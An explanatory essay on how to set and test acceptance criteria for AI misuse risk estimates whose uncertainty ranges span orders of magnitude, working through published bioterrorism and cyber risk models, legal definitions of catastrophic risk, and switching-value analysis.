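# Deciding and reporting when AI misuse risk estimates span orders of magnitude

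## What a misuse risk range is and why it is so wide

A misuse risk estimate is a figure for how much harm people could do with the help of an AI model, or how likely that harm is. The harm might be measured in deaths per year from biological attacks or dollars lost per year to ransomware. Analysts produce these estimates to help AI developers and governments decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. An estimate usually comes with an uncertainty range, which covers the values the analyst finds plausible, and the top of that range is often a hundred or more times the bottom. A range straddles the acceptance criterion, which is the highest acceptable level of risk, when it includes values both above and below it.

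In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) estimates how much future AI systems could add to the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. He puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. He compares this with OpenAI's definition of "severe harm", which covers thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage", and he interprets the dollar part as $100 billion. Suppose a developer had this estimate for one of its models and refused to release any model that adds more than $100 billion of harm a year. The model would be at a tenth of the limit by the bottom of the range and at ten times the limit by the top, so the same estimate could support either releasing the model or withholding it.

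(The choice of unit matters too. Counted in deaths, Righetti's range starts at roughly 1,000 a year, so even its bottom end comes close to "thousands". To get dollars he multiplies deaths by $8.75 million, a US government figure for what it is worth to prevent one death. With $3 million, which his appendix treats as defensible for a worldwide estimate, the central figure drops to about $36 billion. That is a choice about values, and the range does not include it.)

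### Reading the figures

One of Righetti's side calculations illustrates most of the statistical terms. He estimated how many bioterrorism attempts to expect in the United States in a year by combining guesses about extremist beliefs and how often people act on them. The result is a distribution, which is a range of possible values, some more probable than others.

- The *median* has half of the distribution below it and half above. Here it is 0.1 attempts a year, or one per decade.
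- The *mean* is the average of all the values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.46, because a few very high values pull the average up and leave the median where it was.
- A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of the distribution lies. The 5th percentile here is 0.0056 attempts a year (one in about 180 years) and the 95th is 1.7.
- The *uncertainty range* runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Righetti calls it a 90% credible interval. Here the top is about 300 times the bottom, or two and a half *orders of magnitude*, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten.

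The analyst still puts a 5% probability on values above the top of such a range, so the top is not a worst case. Orders of magnitude are also easy to miscount. Elsewhere in the same appendix, Righetti describes a hundredfold range as three orders of magnitude, when it is two.

*Expected harm* is harm averaged over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A 1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, with no deaths otherwise, has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths a year, even though nobody dies in 99 years out of 100. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year is the same kind of average, and his range of 1,200 to 305,000 shows how unsure he is about that average, not how much deaths would vary from year to year.

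*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Righetti's central estimates are 2,000 deaths a year without the AI capabilities he considers and 14,000 with them, so the marginal risk is about 12,000. The ranges around these estimates overlap heavily (146 to 35,000 without AI and 1,200 to 305,000 with it), but this doesn't mean that AI could plausibly add nothing, because much of the uncertainty is common to both. For example, both figures depend on how deadly engineered epidemics turn out to be, so they would rise or fall together. The added risk therefore needs its own range, which Righetti gives as 0.1 to 10 percentage points of annual epidemic probability, with a central estimate of about 1 point.

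A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. One of Righetti's is met if, in a controlled trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who complete a set laboratory task is 10 percentage points higher with AI help than without it. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

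Those researchers, who work at the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI, object that current industry frameworks measure only capability, which is the source of the risk, and leave out who the attackers are, whom they target and how an attack turns into damage. The objection seems right to me in substance, but anyone who wants a figure for risk then has to estimate those factors as well and multiply the estimates together.

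### Why multiplication widens the range

Take an invented threat with three uncertain factors, each independent of the others.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks attempted per year | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
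| Product: deaths per year | 3.2 | 100 | 3,200 | 3 |

No single factor is uncertain by more than a hundredfold, yet the product is uncertain by a thousandfold. The reason is that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(attempts × success × deaths) = log(attempts) + log(success) + log(deaths)

Multiplying the factors therefore means adding their uncertainties on a logarithmic scale. When the factors are independent, the variances of the logarithms add. If each factor also follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve once plotted on a logarithmic scale), the widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

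total width = √(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3 orders of magnitude

Three independent factors would all fall below their 5th percentiles together only once in 8,000 times, so multiplying the three low ends together and then the three high ends gives a range that is far too wide. That range is 0.3 to 32,000 deaths, which spans five orders of magnitude.

The widths are squared before they are added, so the widest factors contribute most to the combined range. Learning the exact number of attempts would shrink the thousandfold range only to about 670-fold. Narrowing either of the other two factors from a hundredfold to a tenfold range would shrink it to about 280-fold.

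Independence is a strong assumption, though. If attackers try more often once they see attempts succeed, the first two factors rise together and the true range lies between three and five orders of magnitude. In Righetti's model, the estimate stays under 10,000 deaths a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises to 10%, and under 33,000 if only the share of them willing to attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, the estimate exceeds 100,000. He warns that leaving out such interactions may lead to a large underestimate.

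### The GovAI estimate

Righetti's model multiplies six parameters:

actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths

The model combines six estimates: how many people have the education and money to try, what share of them could do the laboratory work, what share of those would get past practical obstacles and the police, what share would want to attempt an attack in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. It uses separate estimates for biologists with laboratory doctorates (about 150,000 people worldwide), science and engineering graduates (about 20 million) and everyone else with the means (about 200 million).

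The evidence behind these parameters is very uneven. Education statistics support the head counts fairly well. For radicalisation there is almost nothing to count, so Righetti averages two indirect methods and estimates one person in a billion per year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. He does not expect further research to narrow this range much. In one of the two methods, which starts from people's beliefs, the range widens at each step, from tenfold for the number of people with the relevant beliefs to twentyfold for the number who hold an extreme version and 300-fold for the number of attempts.

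He combines the parameters with a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the product, and repeats this 100,000 times. It then sorts the products from lowest to highest. The 5,000th is the 5th percentile, the 50,000th is the median, and the 95,000th is the 95th percentile.

The AI scenario assumes systems that coach users through laboratory work and planning, with no added safeguards. Righetti raises the laboratory success rate of graduates from 1% to 11% and doubles the biologists' rate. He also doubles the willingness to attack among everyone except the biologists, reasoning that more people will try something that looks feasible. The number of capable people then rises about elevenfold, but the annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong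 to groups he considers less likely to attack.

| Estimate | Without the AI capabilities | Top ÷ bottom | With them | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, Righetti | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 18 | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] | 24 |
| Annual probability of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 70 | 1.0% [0.15–13%] | 87 |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 240 | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] | 254 |
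| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 [100–68,000] | 680 | 8,000 [550–250,000] | 455 |

Each ratio is the upper end of the published range divided by the lower end. The ratios grow down the chain, as expected when uncertain quantities are multiplied. The triangle rule is only a rough guide here, because it would combine a 70-fold range for the probability and a 100-fold range for deaths per epidemic into a range of about 500-fold, while the simulation gave 240-fold.

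The figures Righetti labels "expected deaths" are medians, though a reader would normally take the label to mean averages. The caption of his main chart identifies the plotted values as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and he gives the median as about 2,000 deaths when discussing the simulations. Multiplication also suggests that 2,000 is not an average, since 0.15% of 2.5 million, his central figure for deaths per epidemic, is 3,750. The label has some basis, because each simulated value is an expected figure, calculated as a probability times a death toll. But 2,000 is the middle one of 100,000 such values, and their mean would be several times higher.

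Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the estimate in March and April 2025. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for each parameter, saw the model's results from their inputs, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from those results. The overall judgement mattered because of a known bias in estimating long chains of probabilities. People tend to set the later probabilities too low because they forget that anyone who completes the early steps is unusually able.

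Righetti concludes that the reviewers' figures mostly match his own. On the totals they do, but two things weaken the agreement as evidence. The reviewers had seen his numbers first, and he concedes that this may have anchored them. The group range is also a median of the individual low ends and a median of the individual high ends, which hides the spread between people; on some parameters, the ranges of two reviewers did not overlap at all. The experts taken alone gave 5,000 deaths a year without the AI capabilities [58–237,000] and 7,000 with them [500–550,000]. The gap between those medians is 2,000 deaths, a sixth of Righetti's 12,000. (Subtracting medians is a crude way to get at marginal risk, but a sixfold difference is hard to put down to that.)

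A larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute is a better check on anchoring, because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters had not seen Righetti's estimates. By his account, the closest comparable answers put the annual probability at about 0.3%, rising to about 2%. Both figures are twice his, which is close by the standards of this field, though he used other answers from the same survey to set his parameters.

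### The SaferAI cyber estimates

Risk estimates for ransomware, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, span about as wide a range as those for the kind of epidemic Righetti describes. Ransomware attacks happen all the time, while nobody has yet caused an epidemic in that way, so the lack of a record to learn from doesn't fully explain why the ranges are so wide.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, built with the six-step method from SaferAI's methodology paper. Analysts choose scenarios, break each one into factors, estimate those factors without AI, pick measurable indicators of AI ability, ask experts how the factors would change as the indicators rise, and run a Monte Carlo simulation on the answers. The indicators in this paper are two sets of computer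 security test problems. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, so the estimate of every factor includes uncertainty.

Without AI, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms cause an estimated $102 million of damage a year. This baseline multiplies 10 criminal groups by 200 attacks a year each, a 6.4% chance of success, and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. With the best AI systems of late 2025, the simulated total runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, and the most likely value (the *mode*, not the median or mean) is $103 million.

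| Factor, with late-2025 AI | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Probability of success | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total damage per year, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

Under the triangle rule, the four factor ranges combine to about 200-fold, almost exactly the 199 that the simulation gave. None of the four ranges looks outlandish alone, but together they span more than two orders of magnitude. Past data are of limited help because attackers do not publish their failures and many victims do not report attacks. Even for the mean ransom payment across firms of all sizes, the industry figures that Murray and colleagues consulted range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, though they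 do not all cover the same year.

For hypothetical AI systems that can solve every problem in both test sets, the total runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. This range is wider in dollars than the previous one, but the ratio of top to bottom falls by half, to 96. The lower ratio doesn't mean that more is known about the risk. Language models simulating experts produced these figures, because a full round with human experts was too laborious to repeat for all nine scenarios. Nine human specialists did estimate this one scenario, and their distributions grew longer tails as the assumed AI ability rose, as one would expect when people are asked about systems that nobody has seen. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern and were less uncertain overall, so the 199-fold and 96-fold ranges are probably too narrow. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for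 decisions yet.

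## Writing an acceptance criterion that a range can be tested against

An acceptance criterion is usable if two people who apply it to the same range get the same answer. "No more than $100 billion of added harm a year" fails that test because it doesn't specify which losses count, what baseline the harm is added to, or which point of the range has to be below $100 billion. A decision-maker who settles those questions after seeing the estimate can choose answers that make the model acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want the limit set beforehand because companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight. They concede that an advance limit also gives companies a reason to produce lower estimates.

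### What a criterion has to fix

Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics shows how much each choice matters. His range of $10 billion to $1 trillion a year corresponds to about 1,100 to 114,000 deaths a year.

The first choice in writing a criterion is the unit of harm. Regulators of dangerous industries often limit both *individual risk*, which is any one person's chance of being killed in a year, and *societal risk*, which is the chance of a single accident that kills many people. Koessler and colleagues collect examples of both. UK nuclear regulators treat an individual risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Righetti's estimated deaths, spread over the world's 8 billion people, give each person a risk of between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 70,000 a year. That whole range is below the unacceptable level, and its low end is broadly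 acceptable.

A UK limit on societal risk, for the transport of dangerous substances, gives the opposite answer. It rules out a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Righetti's added chance of an epidemic starts at 1 in 1,000 a year, and his central epidemic kills 2.5 million, so his estimate fails at every point in the range. (A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 100,000 times stricter again. Copying a limit from another industry can therefore leave more room for choice than the estimate itself does.)

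The result can differ just as much between a limit on a single incident and a limit on a yearly total. A limit of $1 billion a year falls inside Murray and colleagues' range for ransomware damage to small and medium-sized firms, which extends to $1.75 billion. A typical attack falls far below a limit of $1 billion per incident, since recovery costs less than $2 million even at the 95th percentile.

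The criterion's time period matters most when a developer cannot undo a release, as with open weights, which anyone can download and keep. An added risk of 1 percentage point a year accumulates to almost 10% over ten years. A model with that risk would meet a 5% limit over one year but exceed it over ten. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months may suit AI because it matches the business cycle, but they note that building a biological weapon can take several years, so some of the harm would fall outside the period.

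For existing risks that AI increases, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on marginal risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The criterion must also specify a baseline. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. On Righetti's central figures, either model alone would add about 12,000 deaths a year compared with a world without AI. If the baseline is a world where one model is already public, the other adds close to nothing and meets the limit. If each developer includes the other's expected release in its baseline, both models meet it. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to.

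A criterion is also ambiguous if it doesn't state whether it covers one model or all of them. Righetti's $100 billion is for AI systems in general. Ten developers could each attribute a tenth of it to their own model and pass a limit of $50 billion per model, even though their combined total is twice that limit. US regulators of rocket launches had a similar problem with separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

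The criterion also has to specify the release condition, meaning who can use the model and how, because the same model may be acceptable under one form of access and not another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a public API, lower for vetted users and possibly higher for open weights. On the paper's illustrative figures, a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of cyber harm a year through a public API. To bring that below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

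Finally, the criterion has to specify which statistic must meet the limit. Righetti's range runs from below a $100 billion limit to above it. His median is exactly at the limit, but the mean exceeds it, at about $270 billion if the range is lognormal.

A criterion with all of these parts might read as follows (the number is invented):

> In the 12 months after release, offering this model through a public API must not add more than 100 expected deaths worldwide from biological attacks, compared with a world without general-purpose AI models. The 95th percentile of the estimate must be below this limit.

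Koessler and colleagues would also want a rule on causation. A developer might count harm by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some regulators would object to using expected deaths as the measure, because it treats a 1% chance of a million deaths the same as 10,000 certain ones. The Dutch nuclear limit is stricter about large accidents, lowering the acceptable probability a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths.

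### The definitions in force

Laws in California and New York share a definition of "catastrophic risk" from AI that specifies how large the harm must be. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the policy database AGORA reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

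The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which Anterola and colleagues still cited in July 2026, defines "severe harm". Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, as they quote it, sets thresholds for models that give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

| Part of the criterion | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
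| Amount of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or "hundreds of billions of dollars" of economic damage | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| Incident or total | Single incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Likelihood | "Foreseeable and material" | Not stated | Part of "expected harm" |
| Period | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
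| Baseline | Excludes information publicly available from sources other than foundation models | Not stated in the definition; the tools of 2021 for its "High" biological threshold | A world without generative AI, for its cyber threshold |
| Statistic of the range | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The two state laws specify severity precisely but leave likelihood vague. Any epidemic of the kind Righetti describes would far exceed 50 deaths, so the only question is whether an added chance of 0.1 to 10 percentage points a year is "material". One reader could call the whole range material, while another who sets the threshold at 1 in 20 would apply the word only to the top of the range.

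Which harms count also matters a great deal. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 with a limit of 100 people. Halving that limit makes little difference to a range that spans a factor of a hundred, but the rule on cyberattacks matters much more. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The criminal groups in Murray and colleagues' ransomware model use AI as an aid, so most of that damage would probably fall outside the definition whatever its size. New York also excludes falls in the value of company shares from property damage.

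The single-incident rule also doesn't match how analysts estimate cyber harm. Anterola and colleagues compare their estimate of $67.9 billion a year with SB 53's $1 billion threshold, though they admit that the two measure different things. About 73% of their total comes from unskilled, high-volume attacks such as phishing, none of which would come close to $1 billion alone. Their total could be right even if no single incident met the legal definition.

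Both laws require large developers to publish a framework with capability thresholds of their own choosing and to follow it. Neither forbids releasing a model above a stated level of risk. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Whether a developer is penalized therefore depends partly on how it words its thresholds. This gives developers a reason to write vague thresholds, since it is hard to break one that nobody can test.

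The result of a test can depend on a few words in OpenAI's definition. Righetti's reading of $100 billion looks too low, because "hundreds of billions", also the wording in the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, most naturally means at least $200 billion. If Righetti's range is treated as lognormal, raising the limit to $200 billion lowers the probability that the true harm exceeds it (the *exceedance probability*) from 50% to about 31%. The median then passes, at half the limit, but the mean is still too high.

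It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition refers to a single event or a yearly expectation. Righetti compares it with a yearly average, which puts the limit inside his range. But the wording describes an outcome, so a single event seems the more natural reading. In that case his central epidemic, at $8.75 million per death, costs about $22 trillion and exceeds the limit a hundredfold. The definition sets no maximum probability for such an event. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which uses SB 53's words for likelihood and is no more precise than SB 53.

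Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a real limit on risk, because "expected" accounts for likelihood and "additional" restricts the limit to added risk. But without a figure for "severe", nobody outside the company can test a range against it. If "severe" means $1 billion a year, Righetti's whole range exceeds the limit, but if it means $200 billion, the range straddles it. The phrase could also mean any increase in the chance of a severe event, in which case almost any help to an attacker would count.

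For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU AI Act calls for measures that take into account the "severity and probability" of the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which spells out the Act's duties, leaves developers to set their own acceptance criteria. It calls for a safety margin for uncertainty but doesn't specify the size.

When an estimate spans a hundredfold range, the safety margin alone can decide whether it meets the criterion. Requiring Righetti's 95th percentile to be below a limit amounts to requiring his median to be below a tenth of that limit. A developer who also divides the limit by ten as a precaution has set a hundredfold margin, perhaps without noticing. A criterion should therefore include the margin only once, either as a lower limit or as a higher percentile. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin the more serious and irreversible the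 harm.

### Whether a limit on risk should decide releases

Even a complete criterion may be the wrong thing to base a release on. Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm itself and allow the same limit for cyber and biological risks. Their worry is the estimates. There are few past incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on models and expert judgement, and a company can use the resulting uncertainty to get the number it wants. Tests of what a model can do give far less uncertain results. They therefore recommend using the risk threshold one step earlier:

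1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model that connects AI abilities to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and use that level to help set the capability threshold.

The developer then tests each new model mainly against the capability threshold, and uses the risk threshold to help decide where to set it. A developer might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates if the capability is very beneficial, or if the developer has good reason to distrust the estimates. Koessler and colleagues also allow a limited direct use of the risk threshold. If a model exceeds it, the developer must notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They would give risk thresholds a larger role if estimates became more reliable.

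In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues gave the same advice to NIST, the US standards agency, on its draft guidance. They wrote that comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds should not determine whether a developer deploys a model. Schuett and Anderljung worked on both documents, so this one is not independent support for the view.

One objection to a capability threshold is that it hides the uncertainty without removing it. A trial could show fairly clearly whether a model meets Righetti's capability threshold, the 10-point rise in graduates' laboratory success. But his AI scenario includes exactly that rise, and his estimate of the added harm still spans a factor of a hundred. If a developer chose the threshold because the median harm there is $100 billion, a model right at the threshold would have an even chance of causing more than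 $100 billion in harm. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer would have to place the threshold where the median is $10 billion. Anyone who sets a capability threshold accepts some chance of exceeding a given level of harm, whether or not they write it down.

The reply seems correct, but it doesn't refute the proposal. Koessler and colleagues accept that capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, and they criticise companies for asking whether a capability could cause great harm without asking how likely that is. The main advantage of their approach is that a developer does the uncertain part of the work before it has a finished model and a launch date. That advantage largely disappears if the developer publishes only the capability threshold, because outsiders also need to know the level of risk the threshold represents and which point of the range the developer used.

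Risk estimates that span a range can rarely be tested against published thresholds. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the cyber thresholds of AI companies in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that many rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence. Several use qualitative phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The startup Magic is an exception because its threshold includes at least a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative even when the quantities are uncertain, so that developers can tell when they are getting close. They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked factors where each factor's probability depends on the ones leading into it and changes as evidence arrives. They illustrate the method on phishing but do not propose a specific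 limit.

Anterola and colleagues stay closer to Koessler's approach. They estimate harm in dollars to show which abilities and release conditions deserve attention, but their proposed minimum threshold for cyber risk doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, even occasionally. No model had done so before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

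Capability results can also be quite uncertain, as their proposal shows. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, which is more than an order of magnitude. The result also depends on how much text the model may process during an attempt, so a model that never succeeds within the chosen limit might succeed with a higher one. Anterola and colleagues apply the threshold only if the lower end of the statistical interval is above zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the matter. This rule doesn't help, because one success is enough to put the lower end of their type of interval above zero. To protect against luck, a developer would have to require a lower end above some positive rate, such as 5%, and then justify that rate.

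## Testing whether the decision changes within the range

A hundredfold range is a problem for a decision-maker only if different parts of it lead to different decisions. If a model fails the acceptance criterion even at the bottom of the range, the developer doesn't need a better estimate to rule out the release. To check whether the decision changes, an analyst takes one input, such as the number of attacks a year, and calculates its *switching value*, the value at which the preferred option would change. If the switching value lies within the input's plausible range, uncertainty about that input can cause a *decision flip*. Better data on that input alone would not change the choice if the switching value is far outside the range.

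### Where the method comes from

Governments use switching values to decide whether a project is still worth paying for if a forecast turns out wrong. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to calculate them for the preferred option as a minimum. A companion document, HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), works through an invented project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £0.958 million. The switching value of the investment is the figure that brings the net value to zero:

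£3.54 million − £0.958 million = £2.582 million

The investment can therefore overrun by 29% before the project stops being worthwhile. Equipment costs could rise by about 155% before that happened, because the 40% rise in HM Treasury's worst scenario takes only £150,000 off the net value of £582,000. An official with time to check only one forecast should check the investment forecast.

Whether a 29% margin is enough depends on how wrong such forecasts usually are. For unusual civil engineering projects, HM Treasury suggests adding up to 66% to the capital cost to correct for optimism, so a 29% margin would be thin for such a project.

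In the United States, the method appears as "break-even" or "threshold" analysis in Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on analysing regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should work out how small the benefits they cannot quantify could be before a rule's net benefits fall to zero. The office replaced this version in November 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025 (*Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, 2025).

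In *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2019, Phillippo, Dias and colleagues proposed a similar test, called threshold analysis, for clinical guidelines that compare several treatments. It calculates how far the trial results could shift, through bias or chance, before a guideline panel should recommend a different treatment. If the panel finds a shift of that size implausible, it can make a firm recommendation even from weak evidence. Likewise, a decision about an AI model can be firm despite a poor risk estimate if no plausible error in the estimate would change the decision.

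The main difference is in what would change the decision. A public project fails when its costs exceed its benefits or when another option does better, whereas a misuse criterion is usually a fixed limit on harm that doesn't account for benefits. A developer who wanted to include the benefits could use the method in another way that HM Treasury does, and ask how valuable public access would have to be to justify the estimated harm.

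### The procedure

1. List the options that the decision-maker could really choose. For an AI model these are usually several release conditions, such as open weights, a public API, vetted users and internal use only.
2. Calculate the harm from each option with every input at its central estimate, and note whether it meets the criterion.
3. Solve for the switching value of each input while the others stay at their central estimates. If the inputs are multiplied together, this takes one division. An estimate of $20 million against a limit of $100 million leaves a margin of five, so any one input would have to rise fivefold to flip the verdict.
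4. Compare each switching value with the plausible range of that input. The analyst should write down the range first, because someone who already knows the switching value can choose a range that stops just short of it.
5. Vary the inputs together, especially those likely to rise or fall together, and change the structure of the model as well as its numbers.
6. If there is a simulation, count the draws on each side of the criterion to get the exceedance probability.
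7. Record each option's verdict as holding, flipping, or flipping only under named conditions, and state the conditions.

Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics fails at step 3 against a limit of $100 billion. His median is already at the limit, so the smallest increase in any input changes the decision.

A changed verdict does not always change the decision. If a developer has commercial reasons to keep a model's weights private, it doesn't matter to that developer whether open weights would pass.

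Step 4 also needs care with extreme events. HM Treasury warns that confidence intervals often miss rare outcomes with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. A switching value just beyond the 95th percentile therefore provides little reassurance about biological risk.

### A worked example for cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues publish enough of their cyber model for an outsider to run most of this procedure. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, which can be tested against a reference level of $1 billion.

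They start from the damage that cybercrime already does without AI, which they put at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who combined surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on global security spending. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and calculate the added harm from each:

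existing attempts × extra attempts due to AI (as a share) × success rate × harm per success

For phishing, this is 80 million attempts × 20% × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. Their exposure factor for other release conditions is a separate multiplier for each group of attackers, so the table totals the ten types of attack by group. "Vetted access" is an API open only to users who have passed identity and other checks.

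| Type of attack | Existing damage | Added through public API | Multiplier for vetted access | Added through vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
| Email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
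| Attacks on hardened targets and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $316 million |

The multipliers increase down the table because skilled attackers are harder to keep out. Anterola and colleagues assume that the checks leave the least skilled attackers with about 1% of their access and states with nearly 100%, since states can pose as legitimate customers. Their multiplier also accounts for how much of the model's ability remains available, how fast users can run it, how often misuse escapes detection, and leaks. With open weights, the multiplier is 2 for every group. It is between 0.45 and 0.60 for an API with safety filters and close to zero for internal use.

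All the results rise and fall in proportion to existing damage, so the next table covers the range of that input.

| Release condition | Harm if existing damage is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
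| Vetted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

### Public access

The verdict on the public API is very secure against errors in the damage figure. Harm would fall to $1 billion only if existing damage were about $7.4 billion a year:

$500 billion × (1 ÷ 67.9) = $7.4 billion

That is less than a thirteenth of the low end of the range. It is also less than half of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, and those reports cover only a fraction of cybercrime worldwide.

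A more serious objection is that the model leaves out defence. AI that finds software flaws can also help to fix them, and email providers can use AI to block phishing. Anterola and colleagues test this by reducing the harm in the first two rows of the table, where they think AI defences are most mature. Cuts of 25%, 50% and 75% reduce the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion and $30.7 billion. Removing those two rows still leaves $18.25 billion.

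Combining this with other favourable assumptions can change the verdict. If existing damage is also at the bottom of its range, the harm falls from $18.25 billion to $3.65 billion, which still fails. The result also depends on the success rate for attacks on large firms. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack on a company network. They also multiply the chances of success at each stage of such an attack, which gives 8.4%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold disagreement. Using the lower rate as well reduces the harm to about $0.55 billion, which passes. But this requires defences to remove at least 95% of the harm from phishing, common malware, email fraud and ransomware against small firms, and nothing in the paper suggests that they could.

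The verdict is much more sensitive to the limit. If the limit is $100 billion a year, which is how Righetti interprets OpenAI's "severe harm", the public API passes at the central estimate but fails if existing damage exceeds $736 billion, which is well within the range. The estimate is therefore precise enough to decide whether the API passes with a limit of $1 billion, but not with a limit of $100 billion.

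A verdict that never changes may also mean that the limit does not distinguish between models. In the paper, only the estimate for attacks on large firms depends on how a model performs in the simulated network attack. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulation would still add about $49.9 billion a year. A $1 billion limit measured against a world without AI would therefore have ruled out a public API for models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

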